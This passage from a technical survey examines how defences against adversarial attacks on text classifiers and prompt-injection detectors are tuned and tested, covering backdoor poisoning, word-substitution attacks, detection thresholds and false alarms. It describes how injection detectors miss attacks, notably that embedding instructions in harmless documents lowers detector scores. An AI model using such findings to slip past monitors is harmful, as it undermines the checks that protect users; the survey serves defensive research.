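Testing on new texts with the same attack doesn't show whether the settings work against other kinds of attack. A spell-checker tuned on DeepWordBug's misspellings may correct misspellings in any text but do nothing about synonym substitutions. If the test also uses DeepWordBug, the score will be accurate for that attack but misleading about others.

Lukas and Kerschbaum show how large the difference can be, though for images and a different kind of attack, data poisoning. The attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that a secret mark, the trigger, later makes the classifier give a wrong label. A defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure whether a repair has worked. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore had the defender poison their own model with BadNets, a simple attack whose trigger the defender would know. The defender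 ran a grid search for each of five defences, kept the settings that left the lowest attack success within the 2-point limit, and froze them.

They then tested the defences on BadNets and on five attacks not used in the tuning. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, 13% of BadNets attempts still worked after either weight decay or Neural Cleanse. Against an attack that builds its trigger from adversarial perturbations, 64% still worked after weight decay and 95% after Neural Cleanse. With their own defence, at most 4% of attempts worked for any of the six attacks, so tuning on BadNets was enough for that defence but not for the other two. Each figure comes from a single run.

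*SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) runs a similar test on text classifiers. The defence replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with five small networks, called heads, and combines their outputs using partly random weights that depend on the input. An attack that queries the classifier repeatedly gets inconsistent confidence scores, which disrupts its search but does not necessarily remove the classifier's errors. A temperature setting controls how much a single head dominates.

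Le and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.001 to 1.0. For each dataset, they kept the one with the best average result on validation data under TextFooler and DeepWordBug. They trained 12 models from four architectures and three datasets (film reviews, hate speech and clickbait), then ran 14 attacks afresh against each model without changing the settings. Twelve of these attacks had not been used for tuning.

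Averaging their published results over the 12 models gives the following gains in accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Used for tuning | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Yes | 27.3 |
| DeepWordBug | Yes | 24.2 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 25.5 |
| PWWS | No | 23.8 |
| TextBugger | No | 12.9 |
| PSO | No | 6.3 |
| Average of all 12 other attacks | No | 12.9 |

The average gain on the two tuning attacks is twice the average on the other twelve. Overfitting to the tuning attacks may explain the difference, but some of the twelve also hardly harm an undefended classifier, which leaves little to gain. SHIELD did about as well against BERT-Attack and PWWS as against the attacks used for tuning, which is good evidence that it also helps against attacks it was not tuned on.

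PSO, which searches for substitute words using a population of candidates, is the main exception among the strong attacks. Under PSO, the BERT model for film reviews scored 14% without SHIELD and 12% with it. Testing only on the two attacks used for tuning would not have revealed this. The paper's headline gain of 15% to 70% is relative to the undefended score, but the average gain over all 168 combinations of model and attack is about 15 percentage points.

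### Choosing the layer in latent adversarial training

It is harder to tell which attacks influenced the settings in Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the numbers that the network computes at one of its inner layers. Let f be the part of the network up to that layer and g the part after it. Training then looks for the weights that solve

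min over weights of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum finds the most harmful change δᵢ of size at most ε, and the outer minimum trains the network to give the right answer despite that change. An attacker who sends text cannot make such changes directly. Casper and colleagues reason that inner layers represent more abstract features, so changes there may trigger failures for which nobody has yet found an input.

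Their text experiment used a DeBERTa model that recognises descriptions of people being injured. They compared LAT with adversarial training on word vectors and with random changes to the inner layer, and varied ε to draw a Pareto frontier for each. People had written the adversarial test texts for an earlier study, and none of the three methods used them in training. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than adversarial training did. For removing trojans, which here were mislabelled examples that the model had memorised, the difference was 1.0%.

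Casper and colleagues tried several layers, looking for high clean and robust performance, and chose layer 3 of 24 for DeBERTa. They do not say in the main text which attacks or texts they used to measure robust performance in this search. If they used the same human-written texts as in the final test, they tuned the defence on the test attack, and selection alone might account for a difference of about 1%.

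Their choice of layer 4 of 32 in the Llama-2 experiments counts against this explanation. That layer is at the same relative depth, so the choice looks more like a rule of thumb than a fit to one test set. However, they also report that LAT is sensitive to the layer and takes more effort to configure than adversarial training. Their frontiers pool LAT runs that measured the size of δ in two different ways, which may have given LAT more points than adversarial training.

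The evidence from images is stronger. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than adversarial training did, across 18 attacks that neither method had trained on. Casper and colleagues excluded two other attacks because they were too similar to the training attack. Adversarial training made most of the saved models less robust to the 18 attacks, so testing only on the training attack could have shown an improvement and missed this harm.

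### Tuned defences and untuned rivals

Researchers have more reason to tune a defence they have just invented than to tune the defences they compare it with. If they try 20 settings of the new defence and only one of each of the other defences, picking the best of the 20 noisy scores favours the new defence. Even without noise, the new defence gets the settings that suit the dataset, while the other defences keep settings that someone chose for other data.

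A weakness of the comparison between SHIELD and six other defences is that Le and colleagues searched for SHIELD's temperature but took the other defences' settings mostly from the original papers. To save computing time, they also limited the comparison to three attacks, TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS, two of which they had used to tune SHIELD.

PWWS offers a partial check because it was not used for tuning. With BERT, SHIELD's average lead over adversarial training, its strongest rival on that model, was 15 points on the two tuning attacks and 8 on PWWS. With RoBERTa, the lead was 20 points on the tuning attacks and 14 on PWWS. SHIELD is still ahead on average against the new attack, but its lead is about 6 points smaller. One attack on three datasets is not enough to tell how much of that drop is due to tuning.

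Wang and Lin also treated the defences in their benchmark unequally. For two versions of label smoothing, they tried smoothing values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but did not state which score they used to choose between them. For PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, which all perturb word vectors during training, they used the default settings of TextDefender, a library that came out of Li and colleagues' benchmark. For the two temperature-scaling defences, TTSO and their own TTSO++, they fixed the temperature at 10 and also reported results for other temperatures against the same two attacks as in the main results.

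These are their results for RoBERTa on SST-2, in percent.

| Defence | Main setting | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.79 | 7.80 | 31.52 |
| PGD | Library default | 94.29 | 8.79 | 34.21 |
| FreeLB | Library default | 95.11 | 6.43 | 36.90 |
| TAVAT | Library default | 95.17 | 9.23 | 37.40 |
| Flooding-X | Not stated | 94.95 | 5.44 | 29.65 |
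| Standard label smoothing | Best of five | 94.34 | 11.64 | 44.81 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | Best of five | 94.51 | 23.50 | 52.50 |
| TTSO | Temperature 10 | 94.67 | 45.63 | 56.84 |
| TTSO++ | Temperature 10, plus a small adjustment | 94.78 | 48.93 | 59.91 |

With default settings, the three methods that perturb word vectors hardly improved on the undefended model under TextFooler, and FreeLB did slightly worse. But in the earlier benchmark, Li and colleagues found that FreeLB++, a modified FreeLB, beat every existing defence by a large margin under all their attacks. Wang and Lin did not include FreeLB++, so their results do not rule out such methods. The results are useful to someone who intends to run the library with its default settings.

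Wang and Lin chose the learning rate by clean validation accuracy, and they at least used the same procedure for every defence. This could still favour some defences, because the learning rate that is best for ordinary text may help one defence's robustness and harm another's.

Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain a 40-point lead over PGD, but many of the other leads are much smaller. On SciTail, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 52.21% under TextFooler with TAVAT and 54.47% with TTSO++. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, RoBERTa scored 62.33% with TAVAT and 63.01% with TTSO++. A short search over TAVAT's settings might reverse either result. Wang and Lin list no test set for SIQA, so these scores presumably come from the 1,954 validation questions they also used to choose the learning rate. The standard error on that many questions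 is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the 0.68-point difference between the two defences.

The gap between TTSO and TTSO++ is also partly a question of settings. TTSO++ trains with the temperature

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p),

where H(p) measures how uncertain the classifier is about a text. With two labels and natural logarithms, H(p) is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 24 combinations of four datasets, three models and two attacks, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points. The consistency suggests a real effect, but TTSO with a fixed temperature slightly above 10 might have gained as much. Running that version would show whether adjusting the temperature to each text matters.

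The undefended model needs tuning too. In *FireBERT*, the new defences did much better than the first baseline, an ordinary BERT classifier, on adversarial examples made in advance. But on one dataset, a freshly tuned BERT with no defence was also hardly vulnerable to those examples. As with the reseeded models of Si and colleagues, the fixed examples may have failed only because the model had changed.

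Tuning every defence equally can change which ones look strong. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran their grid search for every defence they compared, including weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights. On CIFAR-10 with 1% trusted data, weight decay matched or beat three more elaborate published defences on all six attacks. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it came close to Lukas and Kerschbaum's own defence.

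### Keeping training, tuning and testing apart

Researchers can remove most of these biases by dividing the attacks as well as the texts. For word- and character-level attacks, the division could look like this.

| Stage | Source texts | Attacks, for example | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training portion | PWWS | Weights of the classifier |
| Tuning | Validation portion | DeepWordBug | Settings of the defence |
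| Test | Test portion | BERT-Attack, human-written examples | Nothing |

Settings chosen by grid search may score well only because they happen to suit the validation texts or the attack used for tuning, so the defence needs to be tested on new texts and with new attacks. Even a defence that isn't trained on attacks needs separate ones for tuning and testing. How much the test attacks need to differ from the tuning attacks depends on what the defence is claimed to resist. PWWS and TextFooler, for instance, both replace words one at a time with near-synonyms, so success against one is little evidence that a defence resists other kinds of attack.

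The data splits must also use different source texts, as they do in Asthana and colleagues' collection. *TextShield* (2023) tests a detector-based defence on 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial sentences that do not overlap with the detector's training data. The validation data need the same separation from the test data.

It also helps to include the tuning attack in the final test, clearly labelled. The difference between the defence's score against that attack and its scores against new ones roughly shows how closely the settings fit the tuning attack, as in SHIELD's results. If the researcher changes the defence because of a poor test result, the test attacks have become tuning attacks, and the new version needs to be tested against different ones.

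Every defence and the undefended classifier should get the same search effort, measured either by the number of settings tried or by computing time. The two measures can differ a lot. In Wang and Lin's measurements on SST-2, training with PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training, while TTSO++ took 1.1 times as long, so almost six TTSO++ runs would fit in the time of one PGD run. A paper should therefore state which measure it used. The range of values also matters, since trying three sensible values is more useful than trying ten that are all far too small.

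Papers should also report clean and adversarial accuracy for every setting in the grid, along with the rule used to choose one. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) gives the chosen values and mentions tuning on validation sets, but its description of the tuning does not name the score used to choose them. One setting is 0.1 for IMDB and 1.0 for AG News, so anyone applying the defence to new data will probably have to tune it again and would need to know the rule.

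With the full grid, readers can apply their own weight or limit on clean loss and judge whether the best setting won by chance. If a smoothing value of 0.3 scores 46% while 0.2 and 0.4 both score 40%, chance is a likely explanation, which a second run with new seeds would test. If the best value is the largest on the list, the list probably needed larger values.

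## Detection thresholds and false alarms on benign text

A detector flags a text when its score reaches a threshold. The threshold determines how many attacks the detector catches and how many ordinary texts it flags by mistake.

### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each text x a score s(x), which is higher the more the text resembles an attack, and flags the text if s(x) ≥ t. Here t is the threshold. Researchers describe the outcome with four measures:

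- true positive rate, or recall: the share of attacks that the detector flags;
- false positive rate: the share of benign texts that it flags;
- precision: the share of flagged texts that are attacks;
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall both are.

The share of missed attacks is 1 minus the true positive rate. Raising the detection threshold never increases the true or false positive rate, so reducing false alarms this way usually means missing more attacks.

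Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10,000 inputs contain 100 attacks, and the detector's owner can choose between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Attacks flagged | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Benign texts flagged | 990 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| All flags | 1,080 | 159 |
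| Precision | 8.3% | 37.7% |

If 100 of 10,000 texts are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate flags 12 texts for every attack it finds, and someone has to check them all. The high threshold reduces this to fewer than three but misses 40 attacks instead of 10. Switching from the high threshold to the low one catches 30 more attacks and adds 891 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm.

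If π is the share of attacks among all inputs, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, apply this to a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on test data in which about half the prompts are attacks. Its precision would be 89.3% if one prompt in ten were an attack, and 7.0% if one in a thousand were.

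### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common attacks are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector in use has one threshold, and usually only the small part of the curve where false alarms are rare is acceptable.

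A detector that scores 2% of benign texts above every attack and the other 98% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.98. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches no attacks, because every text it flags is benign. To catch any, its owner has to accept a false positive rate of 2%. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, that means about 200 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of the flagged texts are attacks.

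The threshold can also be in the wrong place. If all attacks score 0.2 and all benign texts score 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a detector with the common default threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

### Two detectors for word substitutions

Attacks such as PWWS tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, used this tendency to build a detector called FGWS. It works in three steps:

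1. Find the words whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a limit δ.
2. Replace each with its most frequent near-synonym, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text if confidence in the original prediction drops by more than γ.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and a RoBERTa classifier then labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. When FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, the classifier labelled it positive again, with 99.9% confidence. Ordinary texts contain rare words too, especially names. In a benign review that mentioned a Tony Hawk skating video, FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "techno" with "music", which changed the predicted label and caused a false alarm.

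The two settings of FGWS need different data. Mozes and colleagues chose δ using adversarial examples made from the validation texts with a simple synonym attack. They chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the unaltered validation texts. On the test data, it flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. SST-2 has only 872 validation sentences, so chance could easily explain the extra 1.4 points.

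At these thresholds, FGWS detected 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks against RoBERTa on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2. If one text in a hundred were such an attack, the SST-2 figures imply that only about 5% of flagged texts would be attacks. Mozes and colleagues also lowered the false positive rate to 5% and 1%. With these stricter limits and four different attacks, the detection rate of FGWS ranged from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2. On IMDB, its lowest rate was 33.6% and its highest 90.0%. If one text in a hundred were again an attack, even a detection rate of 31.7% would mean that 24% of flagged texts were attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

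Robust density estimation, from Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, looks for unusual features inside the classifier instead of rare words. Near its output, BERT represents each text as a vector z of 768 numbers. For each label k, the method fits a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ to the vectors of the training texts. The log density of a new text with predicted label k is

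−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) + a constant for that label.

A low density means the text is unusual for the label it received, so the detector flags it. Estimating a covariance in 768 dimensions is unreliable, so Yoo and colleagues first compress the vectors to 100 dimensions. They then fit the distribution to the most tightly clustered subset of texts so that a few odd training examples don't distort it.

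Robust density estimation needs the classifier's training texts but no adversarial examples, even for tuning. Yoo and colleagues compared it with FGWS, which they tuned on validation examples from each attack used in the test, and this should have helped FGWS. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, robust density estimation detected 93.8% of BAE's adversarial examples on IMDB with BERT, and FGWS detected 62.1%. BAE uses BERT to choose substitutes, so it probably relies less on rare words.

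Their results also include a case where the detector with the higher AUROC caught fewer attacks at a fixed false positive rate. For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa with SST-2, robust density estimation had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.864 for FGWS, but at a 10% false positive rate it detected 67.7% of the attacks, while FGWS detected 80.8%.

Yoo and colleagues define true positive rate as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is precision, but the values they report are recall. With equal numbers of adversarial and benign texts and a false positive rate of 10%, precision cannot exceed 1 / 1.1, or 90.9%, yet their table has values up to 98.9%. Treating the values as recall also reproduces their F1 scores. For example, a recall of 96.6% gives a precision of 0.966 / 1.066 = 90.6% and an F1 of 93.5%, which is the F1 they report.

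This recall covers only attacks that fooled the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues added the failed attempts, AUROC dropped sharply for the subtler attacks, partly because some failed attempts hardly differ from the original text.

They also tried a less balanced mixture, with about one adversarial text for every nine benign ones. For a stricter version of TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, this lowered F1 from 95.0% to 73.7%. Recall stayed at 98.8% and AUROC hardly changed, so the detector still separated the two kinds of text about as well as before. The F1 and recall figures imply that precision fell from about 91% to 59%.

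### Benign prompts that look like attacks

False alarms are a particular problem for prompt-injection detectors, because ordinary requests can use the same words as attacks. For example, someone may ask how to write a system prompt, or why a certain phrase is dangerous. Flagging such requests is called over-defence.

NotInject, a test set from *InjecGuard* (2024), measures over-defence with 339 benign sentences. To build it, *InjecGuard* identified words that are much more frequent in known injections than in ordinary prompts, then removed those that appeared by accident. Language models wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words. The set contains 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

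Benign sentences with more trigger words can cause more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, in a set of 113 sentences, the safety classifier Granite flagged 1.77% (2 sentences) when they had one trigger word and 10.62% (12) when they had three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.54% (4). With counts this low, small differences between detectors may well be due to chance.

The new detector in that paper, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms on the 339 sentences, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9% on sentences of this kind. NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would do equally well. The result therefore has to be read alongside a detection rate.

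*CAPTURE* (2025) puts NotInject's trigger words into benign requests for particular applications, such as a film or stock-market assistant. It uses 339 of these requests for training and 171 for validation and testing. GPT-4o wrote both groups, so it is hard to tell whether a detector trained on the first group has learned to accept benign requests in general or only those in GPT-4o's style.

### False alarms in PIDS-Bench

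Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, using five random seeds for each. One was a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and the other two were neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They measured false alarms on benign prompts from three places. Some came from the same sources as the training data. Another 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts. The last 600 were written for the benchmark to resemble attacks.

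The table shows false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | Public prompts on security and related topics | Prompts written to resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 on the ordinary test, 0.988, but flagged almost a third of the public prompts. Mislabelled prompts can't explain this, because two people who independently checked 200 of the difficult benign prompts disagreed only once on whether a prompt was benign.

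Vocabulary causes some of the false alarms. A simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns flagged 22.9% of the difficult benign prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Instruction-like wording also contributes. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with constructions such as "act as a", and 24.7% of the others.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark, but barely changed on the public prompts, from 31.4% to 31.0%. If they had tested only on prompts written in the same way as the new training examples, they could have concluded that over-defence was solved. Training examples taken from public conversations might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

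The 31.4% is a rate for one topic and not an estimate for everyday traffic. If 5% of benign prompts were like the public ones and the rest like the ordinary test, DeBERTa's overall false positive rate would be

0.95 × 1.24% + 0.05 × 31.44% ≈ 2.7%.

That is still more than twice the rate on the ordinary test, and most false alarms on requests from people who work on security would come from this small part of the traffic.

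Released detectors' error rates differed widely. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's injection detector missed 14.2% of attacks in the ordinary test and flagged 21.6% of all the difficult benign prompts. DeBERTa-PI missed only 5.6% of attacks but flagged 80.4% of the benign prompts. PromptGuard 2 flagged fewer benign prompts, 15.2%, but missed 63.1% of attacks.

### Setting the threshold on benign or mixed data

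To set a threshold on benign data alone, a researcher scores a sample of benign texts and chooses t so that a fixed share of them, say 1%, scores t or higher. This requires no attacks and limits false alarms on texts like those in the sample. It does not limit missed attacks, and the researcher has to test the detector on attacks to find out how many it misses.

With a mix of benign texts and attacks, the researcher runs a grid search over thresholds and keeps the one that scores best on F1 or another metric. This accounts for both false alarms and missed attacks, but the chosen threshold depends on which attacks are in the sample and how many.

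The example with 10,000 inputs shows that the threshold with the best F1 depends on the proportion of attacks. On a balanced sample, the low threshold has an F1 of 0.90 and the high one 0.75, so a search would choose the low threshold. When only 1% of inputs are attacks, the low threshold's F1 is 0.15 and the high one's is 0.46, so the same search would choose the high threshold. A researcher who knows roughly how rare attacks will be can avoid this problem by weighting attacks and benign text to match.

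Shire and Kim chose thresholds by F1 on validation data in which 51% of the prompts were attacks. For DeBERTa, the five seeds produced thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The choice was almost arbitrary because most scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed few decisions and barely affected F1.

For the same reason, a better threshold would not have removed the false alarms. In one run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the difficult benign prompts a score of 0.9 or above. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on a fine grid, and none gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The lowest false positive rate that kept F1 at 0.95 or above averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the logistic regression.

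Rescaling the scores to better match actual probabilities didn't help either. This rescaling keeps the texts in the same order, so moving the threshold on the original scores could already produce the same decisions.

### When the texts change after the threshold is set

At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate depends on the benign texts and the true positive rate depends on the attacks. Both rates differed by subject for Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector. It missed 56.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary and flagged 2.9% of benign code. For legal texts, it missed under 1% of attacks and flagged 25.4% of benign passages, although that figure varied a lot between seeds.

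In *Confidently Wrong* (June 2026), Biswas set detection thresholds on benign data alone and kept them fixed while the texts changed. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt-Guard-2. Each threshold allowed 1% false alarms on 399 benign prompts from a dataset of direct injections, in which the attack is the prompt itself. Biswas also tested the detectors on jailbreak prompts, NotInject, and indirect injections, in which the attack is an instruction inside a document. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others changed the model's task, for example by making it answer in code or in another language.

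Each cell gives missed attacks, then false alarms, in percent.

| Test texts | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8 / 1.0 | 53.2 / 1.0 | 83.7 / 1.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0 / 39.7 | 21.7 / 14.5 | 90.0 / 2.7 |
| Changed tasks in documents | 69.3 / 39.7 | 69.3 / 14.5 | 96.7 / 2.7 |
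| NotInject | – / 46.0 | – / 19.2 | – / 13.0 |

Every detector missed more than half of the direct injections before anything had changed, including the larger Prompt-Guard-2, which had an AUROC of 0.942 on that test. The 1% limit on false alarms held there by construction, but about four benign prompts determined each threshold, so the true false-alarm rate on similar prompts could be from about 0.3% to over 2%.

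False alarms far exceeded the limit on other benign texts, with ProtectAI-v2 flagging 39.7% of ordinary documents. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, far below the usual default of 0.5, so the NotInject figures apply to the detectors at Biswas's settings, not as most people would install them.

Many of the missed injections were effective. Biswas gave the indirect injections to two language models with no other protection, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. The injections the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

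One reason for the misses is that placing an instruction inside a harmless document can lower the score a detector gives it. ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside documents. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the longer input was not the cause. However, all the indirect tests used a single source of documents, and the inputs had a median length of 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the results may not carry over to long emails or web pages.

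Setting a new threshold on the benign documents brings false alarms back to 1%, but ProtectAI-v2 then misses 99.3% of the task-changing injections and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses 96.0%. ProtectAI-v2's AUROC on this test was 0.424, which means benign documents tended to score higher than attacks. Setting the threshold on NotInject instead makes ProtectAI-v2 miss 95.4% of direct injections.

Biswas also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector by asking it whether each text contained an injection. On the task-changing instructions it had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of attacks, with only 0.1% false alarms. Biswas attributes the misses to the threshold alone. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but the AUROC isn't enough to work out how many more at 1% false alarms, and Biswas reports re-tuned thresholds only for the other three detectors.

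A detector's owner could send borderline cases to a person for review, but in Biswas's tests the reviewer would rarely have seen the missed attacks. In every test with enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so most looked as harmless to the detector as ordinary text. Low thresholds guarantee much of this, because with a threshold of 0.004, any missed attack must score below 0.004.

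Calibration error, the usual check on whether scores can be trusted as probabilities, does not reveal the problem. It compares the scores with the actual share of attacks among texts that received similar scores. On documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of 0.062, only slightly lower than a program that scored every text zero would get. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so that program's error would be 60 / 838, or 0.072. On the attacks alone, Biswas found an error of 0.907, meaning that the attacks' scores were on average 0.907 below the correct value of 1.

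## Testing on attacks left out of training and tuning

A defence's score can depend heavily on the choice of attacks, as Biswas found for injection detectors. Researchers therefore like to test on "unseen" attacks, meaning attacks they did not use to train or tune the defence. But an unseen attack can still make almost the same edits as the training attacks.

*TextShield* tests its detector on each of four attacks after training it on the other three. One attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. Another is the Improved Genetic Algorithm, so when the original genetic algorithm is left out of training, the detector has still trained on examples from the improved version.

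### How different a held-out attack can be

The word "unseen" is more useful if a paper also states what is new to the defence. From the smallest difference to the largest, it could be:

- new texts that the same attack altered;
- a longer search by the same attack;
- another attack with the same kind of edit, such as PWWS after training on TextFooler;
- another kind of edit, such as synonyms after training on misspellings;
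- another place or type of insertion, such as a string of odd characters at the start of a text after training on strings at the end.

Success on new texts from an attack used in training shows only that the classifier has not memorised its training examples. Success against a kind of edit left out of training and tuning is much better evidence that the defence will also help against attacks nobody has tried.

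The order is rough, because which difference between attacks matters most depends on how the defence works. The kind of edit matters most for a defence that corrects spelling, but the attack's search method may matter more for one that makes the confidence scores unreliable.

### What TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack share

Evaluations often use these three attacks together. Comparing their components shows how much the attacks overlap, which matters because a defence that resists all three can seem to have passed three separate tests.

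| Component | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Edit | Replaces words | Replaces words | Replaces words |
| Source of substitutes | Neighbours in a word embedding | WordNet synonyms, other names | BERT's guesses from the context |
| Main check on meaning | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Dictionary synonymy | Fit with the surrounding words |
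| Order of the words | Drop in confidence when the word is deleted | Importance combined with the damage from the best substitute | Drop in confidence when the word is masked |
| Search | Greedy, one word at a time | Greedy, one word at a time | Greedy, one word at a time |

The attacks differ mainly in where they get substitute words and how they check that the meaning is preserved. If a researcher trains on TextFooler and tests on the other two, the goal, the kind of edit and the type of search all stay the same.

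A defence that disrupts greedy search can therefore do well against all three attacks for the same reason. SHIELD, which makes the classifier's confidence scores inconsistent, had large average gains against all three and against DeepWordBug, which also searches greedily but edits characters. It gained far less against PSO, which replaces words but searches with a population of candidates. For SHIELD, the search method seems to have mattered more than the kind of edit, although its smaller gain against TextBugger, another greedy attack, doesn't fit this well.

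For other defences, the source of the substitutes matters more. *TextShield* reports that FGWS, the detector that looks for rare words, found 80.1% of PWWS examples on AG News but only 58.3% of those from the Improved Genetic Algorithm, although both attacks replace words. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the rates were 85.6% and 82.8%, so the difference between two attacks can also depend on the dataset.

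### Training on misspellings, testing on word swaps

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how much robustness carries over from one kind of edit to another. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. For one version, they added training examples generated by DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. They then tested this version on DeepWordBug and on three attacks that replace words. For comparison, the table includes a version trained with PGD, which perturbs word vectors during training and uses none of the four attacks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

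| Test | No defence | Trained on DeepWordBug examples | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.96 | 87.12 | 88.24 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 37.43 | 26.05 |
| BAE | 31.39 | 34.74 | 33.65 |
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 22.36 | 19.92 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 26.11 | 26.70 |

Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised accuracy by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug, but by only 3.4 under BAE, 4.5 under TextFooler and 5.7 under PWWS. The gains under the other three attacks were between a fifth and a third as large. These smaller gains are also less certain, since Raina and colleagues report a spread of ±2.57 points for the defended model's score under PWWS.

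Even this partial transfer may have little to do with misspellings. PGD training used no misspelled words, yet average accuracy under the three word-replacing attacks was only 1 point lower with it. Many kinds of perturbation during training might produce a gain of this size, perhaps by making the classifier rely less on single words.

The choice of test attack also changes the comparison between the two defences. Under DeepWordBug, the model trained on DeepWordBug examples leads PGD by 11 points. Testing only on this attack would suggest that adding adversarial examples is far better than PGD. The two defences are close on the held-out attacks, and PGD loses less accuracy on ordinary reviews.

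The experiment covers one direction only. Training on word swaps might help more, or less, against misspellings.

### Strong attacks, weak attacks and where the string goes

Some attacks insert a short string, often gibberish, into a text and leave the rest unchanged, which makes the classifier err. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used three such attacks to study how robustness transfers. All three normally add the string at the end of the text. The string's length is counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.

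- RandomToken adds 10 random tokens, and keeps drawing new sets of 10 until the classifier errs or the budget runs out.
- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, starts with 10 arbitrary tokens. It uses the classifier's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.
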